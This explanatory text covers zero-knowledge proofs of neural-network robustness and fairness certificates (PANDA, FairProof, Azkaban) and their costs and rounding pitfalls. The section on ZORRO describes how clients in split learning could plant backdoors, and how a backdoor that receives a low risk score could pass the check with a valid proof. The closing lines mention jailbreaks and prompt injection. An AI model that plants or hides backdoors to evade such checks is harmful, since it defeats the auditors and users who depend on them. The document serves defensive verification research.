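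Zhong and colleagues showed that four points are enough if the prover chooses the right ones. The gap between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the range or at a point where their slopes are equal. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, one on each side of zero. The sigmoid has a slope of 0.1875 only at −1.10 and 1.10. The test therefore compares the line and the curve at −2, −1.10, 1.10 and 2, and rejects the false line. Replacing 0.52 with 0.55 gives a valid upper bound that passes at all four points.

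A complication arises when one of the equal-slope points lies outside the range. The line may then fall below the curve at that point without harm, but telling the verifier which case applies would reveal something about the range, and so about the weights. For an upper line h, with equal-slope points z₁ ≤ 0 ≤ z₂ and a range from l to u, PANDA uses conditions that cover both cases:

- h is at least σ at l, u and z₁.
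- (u − z₂)·(h(z₂) − σ(z₂)) is at least 0.

If z₂ is inside the range, u − z₂ is positive, so the line must be above the curve at z₂. For the range from −2 to 0.5, CROWN's upper line joins the two ends of the curve and has the same slope as the curve at about 0.95, outside the range. The line is below the curve there, so both factors are negative and their product is positive, as required.

These conditions reject some valid lines, but Zhong and colleagues proved that the lines CROWN chooses always satisfy them. CROWN may have to solve an equation numerically to find a line, such as the tangent that passes through the left end of the curve. The proof leaves out this search and needs only the finished line, table lookups and a few multiplications.

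### Proving times

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA mainly on networks that recognise handwritten digits, using one processor core. In the table, a four-layer network has three hidden layers and an output layer.

| Network | Activation | Proving | Checking | Proof size | CROWN alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 units each | ReLU | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB | 0.0001 s |
| 3 layers, 1,024 units each | ReLU | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB | 0.22 s |
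| 4 layers, 1,024 units each | ReLU | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB | 0.44 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 units each | sigmoid | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB | 0.47 s |
| 4 layers, 1,024 units each | tanh | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB | 0.46 s |

The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters. For the ReLU version, proving takes about 500 times as long as running CROWN, and checking the proof takes about 20 times as long. Anyone who has the weights would therefore find it faster to run CROWN themselves.

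Lookup arguments take most of the proving time, even though matrix products dominate the underlying calculation. For the three-layer ReLU network, lookup arguments took 62% of proving time and matrix products took 8%. Proving still takes 23 seconds for the smallest network because much of the work does not depend on the network's size.

These measurements come from software without the zero-knowledge versions of the protocols. Zhong and colleagues estimate that adding them would increase proving time by only a small constant factor, but they warn that the current software does not protect confidential weights.

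### FairProof and other approaches

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) had already combined certificates with zero-knowledge proofs to show that a network is fair to an individual. The certificate shows that a customer would get the same decision whatever the value of a sensitive feature, such as gender, even if the other features changed by up to ε. The model's owner computes a robustness distance for each value of the sensitive feature and reports the smallest.

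FairProof finds these distances by searching through the network's linear regions. It starts in the region that contains the customer's input and repeatedly crosses the nearest border until it reaches the boundary between two decisions. At (3, 2), the example network's borders are 1.41 and 1.79 away in a straight line, while the decision boundary is 0.45 away, so the search ends before crossing a border. The earlier limit of 1/3 was smaller because it measured the largest change to a single coordinate.

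The proof shows that every region in the search comes from the committed weights, that the distances are correct and that the search always took the nearest border. To keep the arithmetic simple, FairProof measures the distance to the infinite line (or plane) that contains a border, which may be closer than the border itself. The reported distance can therefore be too small but, in exact arithmetic, never too large. The proof also covers the prediction, and it reveals nothing about the weights except how many borders the search examined.

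FairProof suits only tiny networks because it prepares a point in every region in advance, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units. Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of two to eight units. On a German credit dataset, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average and was only 43.5 KB.

Zhong and colleagues ran both systems on one of FairProof's networks, after rewriting a part of FairProof that its developers had not released. PANDA took 35 seconds to produce a proof, and FairProof took 66 seconds. But FairProof's proof was about 200 times smaller and took 0.02 seconds to check, compared with 1.2 seconds for PANDA's. On the smallest digit network, with 20 hidden units, FairProof ran out of time or memory in all five tests.

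Other systems make different compromises:

- *FairZK*, presented in 2025, proves an aggregate measure of fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. This says nothing about whether a particular customer's decision is robust.
- Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, run CROWN jointly between the model's owner and a customer, who can also keep the input and ε secret. It takes 0.1 to 200 seconds. However, Zhong and colleagues note that the method relies on the owner following the protocol and produces no proof that others can check.
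- Han (2025), in *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, proves the results of tests at random points near the input, which gives statistical evidence instead of a certificate.

Random tests can easily miss a small weak spot. At ε = 0.35, the example network refuses applicants in only 0.13% of the square around (3, 2), in one corner, so 1,000 random tests have a 28% chance of finding no refusals. An attacker who searches deliberately would find that corner quickly.

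### Rounding errors in certificates

CROWN's guarantee assumes exact real numbers, but PANDA checks rounded integers. The rescaling rule always rounds down, which is safe for a lower bound but can make an upper bound too low. In the earlier example, rescaling reduced 2.3125 to 2.25, which is not a valid upper bound for a unit that can reach 2.3125. Such errors could in principle accumulate and produce a certificate for a network that is not robust, even though every step of the proof is correct.

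Zhong and colleagues have not proved that this cannot happen. They relied on experiments, in which PANDA accepted every claim that CROWN had certified. In the digit tests, its bounds differed from CROWN's by less than 1% on average for most networks and by up to 6.3% for the largest tanh network. For the network from FairProof, which they quantised to 8 bits instead of 14, the difference was 12.6%. Agreement on true claims does not show that PANDA would reject a false claim designed to exploit the rounding.

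Azkaban, which Das and colleagues developed at about the same time, treats rounding more strictly. Zhong and colleagues report that it proves certificates based on zonotopes and tracks possible rounding errors as intervals, so that quantisation provably cannot make a certificate unsound. They also report that PANDA generates proofs faster and that its proofs are much smaller, and they suggest that a similar analysis might give PANDA the missing guarantee. FairProof's theorem that its distances are never too large applies to a network with real-number inputs, so it does not settle the effect of rounding either.

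| System | Method | Evidence that rounding does not invalidate the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| PANDA | linear bounds from CROWN | experiments |
| FairProof | search through linear regions | the theorem covers exact arithmetic |
| Azkaban | zonotopes | proof, by interval analysis |

A sound certificate for an integer network may be false for the floating-point network that the provider serves. With ε = 0.35 around (3, 2) again, every input in the square rounds at scale 4 to a point with x₁ equal to 11, 12 or 13 and x₂ equal to 7, 8 or 9. The lowest score among these points is 11 − 2·9 + 8 = 1, which represents 0.25, so the integer network approves everyone in the square. But the original network gives an applicant at (2.66, 2.34) a score of −0.02 and refuses them.

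A safety margin can prevent this. Near (3, 2), rounding at scale 4 moves each input by at most 0.125 and therefore the score by at most 0.125 + 2·0.125 = 0.375. A certificate for the integer network covers the original one only if it guarantees a score above 0.375. At scale 16, the necessary margin falls to about 0.094, so the certificate for ε = 0.25, which guarantees a score of at least 0.25, would be enough. In a deep network, the margin would also have to cover errors from rounding the weights, from every later rounding step, and from floating-point arithmetic.

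Little is known about how often certificates fail in this way. Zhong and colleagues compared PANDA's bounds with CROWN's, but they did not search certified regions for inputs that a deployed floating-point model gets wrong. They state that PANDA's certificates do not guarantee the robustness of floating-point models. Serving the integer network instead avoids the mismatch, as it does for proofs of inference. In slides on neural networks that control physical systems, Manino describes a related problem with certificates of stability: a quantised controller can output only certain values, so the existing theory must be revised before it applies.

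### Proving that a defence was run

Proving that someone carried out a defence is often easier than proving that the model is robust. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger et al., 2025) uses this approach to protect split learning, in which many clients train a network together without sharing their data. Each client in turn trains the first and last layers, while a server handles the layers in between. A malicious client could plant a backdoor in its layers, which the server cannot inspect because the clients keep them private.

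ZORRO makes each client check its own work:

1. The client receives several recent versions of the client-side layers, with a note of which one is the most trustworthy.
2. It trains that version further and adds the result to the list.
3. It gives every version a risk score, based on patterns that backdoors tend to leave in the frequencies of the weights.
4. It removes the version with the highest score, updates the note and proves in zero knowledge that it followed the procedure.

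A client that skips the check cannot produce a valid proof, so the others can exclude it. If it runs the check, it has to include its own poisoned layers, which will probably be removed. In experiments, the attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time, and the extra work took less than 10 seconds for a client with a million parameters.

The scoring method makes the result only probable, and the cryptography cannot remove that uncertainty. If a backdoor gets a low risk score, the client can run the check honestly, keep the poisoned version and produce a valid proof. The constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues show that no efficient test can detect some backdoors. PANDA instead proves a statement about the network's behaviour, so an attack that succeeds inside the certified region would mean the certificate or the proof system was faulty.

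### What the certificate does not cover

Every applicant needs a separate certificate. At 226 seconds per certificate, one processor core would take more than seven years to certify a million inputs. Some inputs lie too close to the boundary between approval and refusal to be certified at any useful distance.

A provider could publish proofs for only the inputs it managed to certify. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, CROWN certified 54 of 100 inputs for a network that assesses the risk of medical questions, 18 of 100 for one that controls a simulated lunar lander, and only 3 of 100 for one that detects text written by robots. PANDA then proved all of these certifications, but someone who saw only the proofs would not know that CROWN had failed on the other inputs. An auditor should therefore choose the inputs after the provider has committed to the model, and report the share that the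 provider could certify.

A valid certificate for ε = 0.25 also gives no protection against a change of 0.35. The lender could publish the largest distance it can certify, but an attacker would then know roughly how far the figures have to move.

Many harmful changes are large by any simple measure of distance. Rotating a photograph slightly can change thousands of pixels by large amounts without changing what it shows. An applicant who leaves out a loan may change the debt figure by far more than ε. FairProof handles one special case, changes to a sensitive feature, because such a feature has only a few possible values and the prover can try them all. Rotations, rewritten sentences and forged documents would each need their own definition of the allowed changes and a method for bounding their effects.

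Proving robustness this way is not yet feasible for large language models. FlashProve can prove correct inference for a model with 400 billion parameters, over 100,000 times as many as the largest network in PANDA's tests. CROWN's running time grows with the cube of a layer's width, so it would take about 512 times as long if every layer were eight times as wide. PANDA also handles only ReLU and S-shaped functions in simple layered networks, whereas language models need bounds for softmax and normalisation too.

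Even with a much faster prover, it would still be unclear which changes to the input a certificate should cover. For PANDA's two text classifiers, which each have a single hidden layer of 128 units, a certificate might cover a typing error or a synonym. But a jailbreak can add whole paragraphs to a prompt, and a prompt injection can arrive in a web page the user has never seen.
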